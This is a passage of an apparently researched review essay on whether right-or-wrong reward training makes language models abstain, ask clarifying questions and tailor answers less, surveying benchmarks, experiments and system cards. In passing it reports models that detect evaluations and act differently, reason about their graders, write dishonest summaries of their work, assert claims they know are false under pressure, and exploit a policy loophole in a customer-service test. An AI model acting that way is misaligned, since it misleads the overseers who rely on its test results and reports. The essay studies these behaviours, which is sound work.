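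The researchers also gave 24 of the questions to 126 people recruited online and analyzed the results of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged six questions as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or named what was missing. Participants recognized unanswerable questions well above chance, and every reasoning model abstained less reliably than they did. People also spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

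The comparison favors the people, because they had seen an example of each kind of question and had a button for saying that no answer was possible, whereas the models had to raise the problem in their own words. Dropping the third of participants who failed the check also raises the human baseline. The human result is a useful reference point, but comparing the pairs of models shows more about the effects of training.

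### What the right-or-wrong reward does

The Tülu 3 models allow a closer look at RLVR because their developers released a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) after each stage of training. The models started from versions of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, then went through supervised training on example replies, preference training, and finally RLVR on math and on instructions that a program can check. The table gives the AbstentionBench averages after each stage, in percent, for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

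| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 42 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| Supervised training | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| Preference training | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| RLVR | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |

Over the whole sequence, accuracy rose by 33 points in the small model and 29 in the large one, while abstention improved less, rising by 7 and 17 points. RLVR lowered abstention by two points in the small model and one in the large one. Drops this small could be chance, since the models' replies vary from run to run, but abstention fell at both sizes. RLVR also barely changed accuracy on these questions, so the Tülu models are a weak test of what extended RLVR training would do.

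For requests like the dog owner's, which lack a necessary fact, the sequence looks worse. In the 8B model, abstention on these questions dropped sharply during supervised training and ended below its starting level. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example replies included few requests of this kind. If so, the main damage came from imitation, before any program had checked an answer. (Preference training raised average abstention by ten points at both sizes, which is awkward for the theory that it teaches models to answer at once.)

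The early figures are somewhat uncertain because the marker may have counted some of the pretrained models' rambling as abstention. Tülu's training data also included examples from CoCoNot, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, and this probably improved the later checkpoints' scores.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran a stronger test of the right-or-wrong reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems, all answerable. Every prompt invited the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, but the reward followed ordinary exam marking, so that response received no reward.

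Shi and colleagues tested four models on three sets of unanswerable questions before and after exam-style training. On a set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also got worse. In eight of the twelve results after training, the model refused 1% of the time or less. In one problem, someone erases one of several consecutive integers on a blackboard, and the model has to say which one. The problem is unanswerable because the researchers deleted the detail that fixes where the integers start. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

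Of these studies, this one provides the clearest evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can cause an absolute decline, because it gave the same models the same tests before and after training. But the models had little skill to lose, since before training they refused at most about 20% of the questions, averaged over the three sets.

The count also included only replies whose final answer was exactly "I don't know," so a reply that instead pointed out which number was missing would not have counted. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a new habit of always putting a number in the answer box. This strict count and the lack of any earlier training in refusing may help explain why the loss was so much larger than in Tülu.

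### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Most people would immediately say that the math question "What is the value of a?" can't be answered without more information. DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes and thousands of tokens on it, then answered 2. In cases like this, the model's written reasoning often includes a suspicion that information is missing. On the GSM8K questions with a number removed, this suspicion appeared in 83% to 100% of replies from four open reasoning models, on average within the first four steps. It appeared in 95.5% of R1's replies, but R1 declined to answer in only 16.5%.

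Models tested on AbstentionBench also wrote down doubts and then answered firmly, so the marker found more abstentions when it read their working as well as the final reply. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their working to identify the missing information.

Letting models reason for longer did not consistently make them abstain more often. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed level on the shortened GSM8K questions and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. OpenAI's o1, which has a setting for reasoning effort, abstained on 63% of the shortened GPQA questions at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. The setting made little difference on GSM8K and MMLU.

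Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested whether models know when a problem is unanswerable. They interrupted five reasoning models partway through unanswerable math problems and asked for an immediate answer. On more than half of the problems where a model would otherwise have run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one or more interruptions. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the models' reasoning, its accuracy was usually above 80%.

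They then used the classifier to detect signs of doubt and prompt the model to abstain. Without retraining, the abstention rate of a small R1 distillation rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 62% to 61%. This shows that a model can fail to abstain even when it is able to recognize that it should. The study can't show what reasoning training took away, because it has no measurements from before that training.

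Instructions help for the same reason. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The prompt recovered part of the loss and caused few needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the inability is less fundamental, at least for math problems, because models already do much of the reasoning but don't act on it.

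### Better calibrated, yet readier to answer

Some studies find that reasoning models are better than ordinary ones at judging their own answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.129, while its R1 distillation had an error of 0.042. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72% and 73%, so the improvement didn't come from knowing more.

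Fan and colleagues found that abstention fell from 44.0% to 24.6% in this same pair of models. The two results are compatible, since even a well-calibrated model may answer when it should abstain. Yoon and colleagues required a confidence level with every answer, so any doubt could be recorded there. The trivia questions also had answers, unlike the altered math problems.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement in calibration to the reasoning itself, in which a model considers alternatives and revises its view. Qwen3, which can run with or without this reasoning, was much better calibrated with it, and ordinary models improved when given examples of such reasoning. If the reasoning is responsible, these results are weak evidence about the effect of training on exam questions.

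More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration either. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Letting them search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 48.7% for reasoning alone, which makes sense because reasoning can't supply facts the model lacks.

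Two studies measured confidence before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and tested it on a 2024 math competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error, which counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 0.312 to 0.362. By contrast, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reported that such training lowered the calibration error from 0.528 to 0.457.

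In the second study, calibration improved only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Accuracy rose from 31% to 44%, and the published figures imply that average confidence also rose, from about 84% to 90%. The trained model was more confident in both studies, which doesn't help someone who asks one of the many questions it still gets wrong.

Ma and colleagues also show that the loss can be avoided. They had the model output a confidence level after its reasoning, and rewarded the answer and the confidence level separately. The model was as accurate as with ordinary RLVR, and its calibration error was 0.128, down from 0.435 before training.

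### Adding questions that have no answer

If models abstain badly because training never rewards abstaining, adding a few unanswerable questions to the training set should help. Shi and colleagues repeated their experiment after replacing 10% of the math problems with versions that o3-mini had made unanswerable. On these, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares the two kinds of training by refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems above and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems with answers. All figures are percentages.

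| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 70 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 43 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 70 | 70 |

Three of the models learned to refuse with little loss of accuracy, although accuracy on a small competition set fell by as much as ten points. The smallest model did not learn to refuse until about 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

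These results are the best support for the "never learned" reading. The models rarely refused before training, ordinary training gave them no reason to start, and most could learn to refuse once training gave them a reason. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) assumes the same in its training design, which uses an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, arguing that complete ones alone give "no signal for learning clarification behavior".

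Shi and colleagues also found that what the model learned in math carried over to factual questions. On unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. But that test contains no answerable factual questions, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Their accuracy tests were all in math, so they don't rule out the possibility that the model does this.

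Tsvilodub and colleagues went further and rewarded models for acting on what they notice. Their reward for each reply is

0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the working, and k is the position of the first sentence that says something is missing. If no sentence says so, the last term is 0. Suppose a model notices the gap in its fifth sentence, writes fifteen more, then abstains. It earns 0.625. If it stops after the sixth sentence, it earns about 0.92.

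They trained four reasoning models this way, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention rose by an average of 14.7% according to the paper's summary (the main text gives 17.5 percentage points), and the models' written reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the prompt always warned that information might be missing. It is unclear how well the training would carry over to ordinary requests, most of which an assistant can answer.

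A simpler reward, given only for correct answers and justified abstentions, also raised abstention. On AbstentionBench, it raised abstention more than the new reward did for the 4-billion-parameter models, though with greater losses in accuracy. So a right-or-wrong reward can teach abstention as long as some of the right replies are abstentions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) similarly reports that abstention, useful clarifications and accuracy all rose during reinforcement learning that rewarded each of them.

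The size of the reward also matters. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), small models judge whether a program has a bug. A model gets a reward of b for calling the program correct, even when it isn't. It gets r for calling the program buggy, but only if it gives an input on which the program fails. If the inputs it gives make buggy programs fail with probability p, honestly reporting a bug earns pr on average. Training tended to eliminate honest reports when pr was below b, and never did when pr was above b. But when pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

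Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the rule on school math, with b as the reward for "I don't know" and r as the reward for a right answer. The starting model got about 70% of its answers right, so the rule predicts that it will keep answering as long as b is less than about 0.7r. If b is higher, training may produce an assistant that hardly answers anything.

A model can quickly learn by imitation to answer questions that have no answer. Fan and colleagues trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on just 50 of R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables, and it then abstained less on word problems with missing numbers. R1 had abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so nearly all of the 50 replies gave an answer when none was possible. Training on replies to solvable exam questions might do less harm.

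### Asking and tailoring

Almost all of this evidence concerns abstention, and much of it comes from math problems. AbstentionBench counts a clarifying question as a form of abstention. Its scores therefore wouldn't change if a model stopped asking a dog's owner "How much does she weigh?" and began saying "I can't tell," even though the question is far more useful to the owner.

Studies of how models ask clarifying questions mostly compare finished models, with mixed results. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 asked 354 questions, more than the older Llama 2 13B (276) but fewer than Llama 3.3 70B (383), which isn't a reasoning model. On the general-knowledge questions in RegretBench, Ta and colleagues found that only Gemini 3.1 Pro surpassed GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it replies. GPT-4.1's result shows that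 a model can ask well without reasoning training, but not how such training would affect it.

*Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) measures how often Qwen3's first reply contains a clarifying question, with its thinking mode on and off. The measure is suitable, but switching the mode leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the comparison tests the effect of thinking, not training. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of training. It reports that models trained on clarifying dialogues did worse when the training also included unfiltered reasoning written by GPT-4o. But this reasoning was often wrong or unhelpful, which may explain the worse results.

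Researchers could test the effects of RLVR with people by comparing a model before and after the training. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used this design, having people answer questions from an assistant before and after it was trained to ask better ones. The trained version produced results closer to the intended ones and used about 1,400 fewer tokens per round.

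None of these experiments measured tailoring, and the PrefDisco results came from finished models. The Tülu checkpoints are public, so a simple first test would be to give each one the PrefEval questions, such as the one about jazz and New Orleans.

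## Whether the exam format is the cause

The before-and-after experiments show that exam tuning can make a model less willing to abstain. It takes more than that to conclude that exams have made today's assistants worse at helping people. The full argument has four premises:

1. Developers train models on closed-answer questions, or choose between versions by their scores on them.
2. Such questions give no credit for asking, abstaining or tailoring.
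3. The habits a model learns on such questions carry over to ordinary use.
4. Nothing else in training offsets those habits.

If only the last premise is false, exam questions still push a model the wrong way, but people who use the finished assistant may never notice.

### What developers train on and advertise

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. FrontierMath is a closed-answer exam in research-level mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, so it isn't a closed-answer exam.

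Fortune (2026) noticed that a disclaimer in the announcement described the scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the model's effort settings. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that higher scores are better for marketing. This shows how much a high score matters to a developer, but picking the best of several runs doesn't change the model.

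Developers also test for more than exam performance. One of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish on a new model's tests) covers AIME, GPQA and a multilingual version of MMLU, and has a chapter on honesty that includes a test of false premises. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than an older model.

The evidence about training is better. The Tülu 3 paper describes a stage of RLVR on math problems, and reasoning models in general depend on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what share of their training consists of such problems, but it would be surprising if they used none. So the premise is safe for training, and plausible but less well documented for choosing between versions.

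### What a right-or-wrong mark misses

An ordinary closed-answer exam gives 0 for both a clarifying question and "I don't know", so the second premise is true of most exams almost by definition. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect in training. A user wants a program that splits a text file into words, but leaves several choices open. One reply contains a finished program that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks about the open choices.

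A marker that checks the program gives both replies 0, because the first reply's program is wrong and the second reply contains no program. A model that judges how helpful each reply looks scores the wrong program higher because it seems more complete. When Wu and colleagues simulated the next few turns and marked the result, the reply with the questions scored much higher. So the exam mark doesn't reward asking questions, and the helpfulness judgment, which isn't an exam mark, discourages it.

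The premise isn't true of every possible exam, because an examiner can change the answer key or the marking to reward some of these replies. Such exams are uncommon, but they help identify which part of the format is at fault.

### Whether exam habits spread

A model could guess in exams and still be careful with people, as many students are. GPT-5-mini was cautious on SimpleQA until researchers told it that only right answers would count, so one model can evidently do both.

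Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often distinguish a test from real use, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention the distinction. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to those models' system card, Fable 5 behaves differently when it detects that it is being graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model's written reasoning discusses how its work will be graded or rewarded.

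None of this rules out a model carrying its exam habits into conversation. A model that has learned to reason about its grader might also do so when answering a dog owner, and give a number because a grader would want one.

Other evidence suggests that habits learned on one kind of task do spread to others. When Shi and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable math problems, it also gave that answer much more often to unanswerable factual questions. The reasoning models in AbstentionBench abstained less on average across all its subjects, not only in math. In experiments described below, models taught to ask questions also did so on new kinds of task. If asking spreads, not asking probably does too, although nobody has shown this by training a model on exam questions and then watching it talk to people.

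### How often models ask in ordinary use

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each turn in two collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat and Bing Chat. The chatbots asked for clarification or cleared up a possible misunderstanding in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs.

In a third collection, MultiWOZ, people play the assistant, and they also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The tasks differ, since MultiWOZ consists of staged exchanges with narrower aims, but the chatbots' low rate alone doesn't prove that they ask too little.

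What happened afterwards is more worrying. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3% with human helpers. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human helpers. In WildChat, the chance that a user would try to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start and 30% after an earlier attempt. A question at the start might have prevented some of this, though some corrections may concern plain mistakes that no question would have avoided.

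The researchers then built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. For each one, the model should ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up question or simply answer, depending on how the user was likely to continue. The seven models tested averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The models did almost perfectly on messages that needed only an answer, but asked the right kind of question for only about 2% of the rest.

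Some of those labels are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, but a list of common causes would serve most people who ask it. Still, RIFTS allows a rough check on whether exam habits carry over to real messages. The reasoning model o3-mini and GPT-4o both scored 25.3%, which suggests that models had the habit of answering at once before reasoning models arrived. The equal scores don't rule out exam training as a cause, because GPT-4o also hardly ever asked for clarification, which left o3-mini little room to do worse.

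### Where else the habit could come from

Two other stages of training could produce the same habit. The examples a model learns to imitate may contain few incomplete requests, and preference training may favor a full answer over a question. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for both effects.

They took 100 conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, a model wrote its own version based on the conversation up to that point. In one lesson, a student says they lead their class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulates the student instead.

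The researchers counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and short acknowledgments such as "I see". GPT-3.5 produced 77.5% fewer of these than people did. Teachers asked clarifying questions in 3.8% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%, which is a large relative gap but only 3.2 percentage points. The human fundraisers hardly asked any.

To find the source, the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, first on example replies and then on preferences, and tested it at ten points in each stage. Training on the examples had no clear effect on how closely the model matched people in choosing when to ask or acknowledge. During preference training, the match got steadily worse for all three kinds of message. This may be because 13.8% of the preferred replies in the training data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

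This is stronger evidence about when models ask than about how often. After preference training, the model asked fewer follow-up questions, but its rate of clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The preferences were also synthetic, so they may not reflect what people would choose. The Tülu models don't fit the pattern either. Their abstention rose during preference training, and the smaller one became less likely to abstain over missing facts during imitation training.

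These other causes are compatible with the claim that exam training does harm, since several stages of training can encourage the same behavior. But they mean that removing every exam question from training probably wouldn't produce an assistant that asks when it should.

### The same method can teach asking

The strongest reply to the argument is that reinforcement learning with an automatic check can also teach a model to ask, as long as asking is rewarded. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested this.

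In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) changed 300 programming tasks, half software repairs and half database queries, so that each lacked several necessary facts. A typical task has about four gaps, where requirements are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one request is to count "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". Most gaps appear only once the model has started work. In the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps with access to the database and 11% without it.

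The model can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies a fact only if the question is about one of the gaps. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in at least one of three tries.

| Model | Queries, all facts given | Queries, had to ask | Software, all facts given | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
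| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

These drops are steep because a model has to close every gap to pass. A model with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only about 14% of the time. The models were therefore better at asking than the pass rates suggest, though still far from good.

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In both kinds of task, the trained model found more gaps, asked a larger share of relevant questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on queries also got better at asking in software tasks, and vice versa.

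This reward doesn't depend on whether the finished program works. The model completed more tasks because it had more of the facts. But each test used only 30 tasks, and because every task had gaps, the experiment can't show whether the model would ask unnecessary questions about a complete request. The reward also favors asking. With four gaps, a relevant question is worth 0.3 plus a quarter of a point, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of relevance is above about 15%, while a busy colleague might want a higher chance than that before being asked.

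Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) measured needless questions in *When and What to Ask*. Their benchmark, AskBench, turns exam questions in math, medicine, science and general reasoning into short conversations. The researchers removed or blurred necessary details in 400 of them and added false claims, such as a wrong account of how a diabetes drug works, to another 400. A second model plays the user and grades the result.

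They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR, one on missing details and one on false claims. In the missing-details training, the model lost 2 points for answering before the last turn and 0.8 for asking an irrelevant question, and it gained 1 for a question that covered every missing detail. It also gained 1 for a correct final answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. The table shows the results in percent.

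| Measure | Before training | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when details are missing | 33.2 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
| Conversations with a needless question | 0.3 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| Right answers when claims are false | 44.3 | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| Conversations with a needless question | 0.8 | 21.0 | 46.3 |
| Clear tasks answered without a question | 100.0 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
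| Accuracy on ordinary math questions | 76.0 | 78.0 | 72.0 |

Both versions gave many more right answers in conversation, but they also asked unnecessary questions. The fall from 100% to 62.5% or 50% on clear tasks looks serious, but the test seems to have had only eight clear tasks, since every published rate for it is a multiple of one eighth. Some unnecessary questions are to be expected after this training, because every practice request had something wrong with it.

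The gains on other exams were suspiciously large. The version trained on false claims went from 30.9% to 78.1% on graduate-level science questions, overtaking GPT-4.1, which is hard to believe of a 7-billion-parameter model. The same marker supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the model may have learned to give answers that this marker scores highly. The gains on missing details are more trustworthy because the ranking stayed the same when the researchers used a different marker.

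Zhao and colleagues also trained a version by imitation, using example conversations in which an assistant asks before it answers. This version asked more questions, but its score on HealthBench, a medical test marked against doctors' criteria, fell from 52.6% to 24.7%. The version trained with RLVR on missing details rose to 60.6%. In this comparison, RLVR, which critics blame for bad habits, did less damage than imitation when used to teach a model to ask questions.

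CollabLLM provides some evidence from real users. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by rewarding it for how a simulated conversation turned out, including the quality of the result and the amount of text the user had to read. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

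These experiments refute the strong claim that checkable rewards inevitably make a model worse at helping. They support the weaker claim, however. If a model learns to ask questions because asking is rewarded, it is reasonable to expect that training that never rewards asking will teach it not to ask.

### What deployed models do

The fourth premise is false as stated for at least one major developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, reports that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns, more than twice its rate on the simplest tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

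Claude itself classified the reasons for the stops. Claude Code paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), so Claude Code had evidently not asked for everything it needed.

Training a model to ask questions doesn't guarantee that the questions will be useful. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops to ask. HiL-Bench gives some support to the concern about unnecessary questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4, but only about a quarter of its questions were relevant.

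OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, the model can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. Each question then delays the user less, so more questions are worth asking. The announcement states what OpenAI wants from the model, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate. Among earlier models tested on HiL-Bench, GPT-5.5 completed 32% of the software tasks when it had to ask, up from 1% for GPT-5.4. Something in GPT-5.5's training helped, whether or not OpenAI was aiming at this skill.

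System cards cover other parts of the problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the one for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results next to the best earlier Claude model on each test. The share of false premises handled honestly rose from 76% to 80%. On requests that referred to missing material, such as an absent file, the score rose from 80.8% to 93.8%. Over the same period, the share of right answers on SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, rose from about 46% to 70.2%. Nothing here got worse as accuracy improved, although honesty about false premises improved much less than factual recall. (The scales differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable.)

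When a user hands over a whole task, it matters whether the assistant admits what went wrong. The Fable 5 system card includes a test of whether summaries of programming work are honest. Digital Applied reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training only for a passing result would not reward a model for reporting obstacles, so a difference this large suggests that Anthropic did something to counter that.

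Not every result has improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's report on Fable 5, notes that the model ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but fifteenth for admitting ignorance instead of answering wrongly.

A good result from a finished model could mean that exam training did no harm or that other training repaired the harm. The results do rule out the claim that exam training does damage that nothing offsets. They don't show that any repair is complete, and the fifteenth place and the low HiL-Bench scores suggest that it isn't. Tailoring is the least clear case, since none of these results measures it.

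### Closed answers, single turns and marking

Changing one part of the exam format at a time can show which skills earn credit after each change. The table applies when the rest of the format stays the same.

| Design | Credit for asking | Credit for admitting ignorance | Credit for tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, marked right or wrong | No | No | No |
| One reply, with a penalty for errors | No | Yes | No |
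| Several turns, with the final answer marked | Yes | No | No |
| One reply, with a separate key for each stated reader | No | No | Yes |

Exams fail to reward asking questions mainly because they allow only a single turn. AskBench and CollabLLM both check math answers against a stored key, as an exam does, but they check after the user has replied, so a question can still earn a reward. Wu and colleagues also trained models with the same quality measures applied only to the immediate reply. On document writing, these models did worse than models trained to look at least one turn ahead.

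Allowing extra turns creates a new problem if the marking ignores the user's time, because asking a question then raises the model's score even when its guess is almost certainly right. To prevent this, the marker has to deduct something for each question, and training has to include plenty of requests that need no clarification.

Exams fail to reward admitting ignorance because of how they are marked. Allowing a conversation doesn't help if nobody can supply the answer, and a final "I don't know" still doesn't match the key. AskBench has this problem because its marker can only label the last reply right, wrong or still asking. Penalizing wrong answers fixes this without extra turns.

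A rigid marker can misjudge a conversation as well as an exam answer. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a customer-service test in which a traveler wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow this, so the test expected a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, which the rules permitted, and the marker counted this as a failure. Anthropic praised the solution in its announcement. But in the system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), the company called it exploiting a loophole, and found that the model stopped doing it when the policy's intent was clearer. Whether the reply was good depended on what the airline wanted, which the marker couldn't take into account.

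The closed answer itself is most at fault in tailoring, because no list of keys will cover everyone who might ask about compound interest.

The premise about training therefore holds, and the premise about credit holds for exams as developers usually write them. Exam habits probably spread to conversations with real people, but this is unproven. The premise that nothing offsets these habits is false for current assistants, though the offset looks incomplete. Exam training is probably one cause of the habit of answering immediately, alongside preference training and imitation. Most of the harm comes from grading a single reply as though no conversation could follow.
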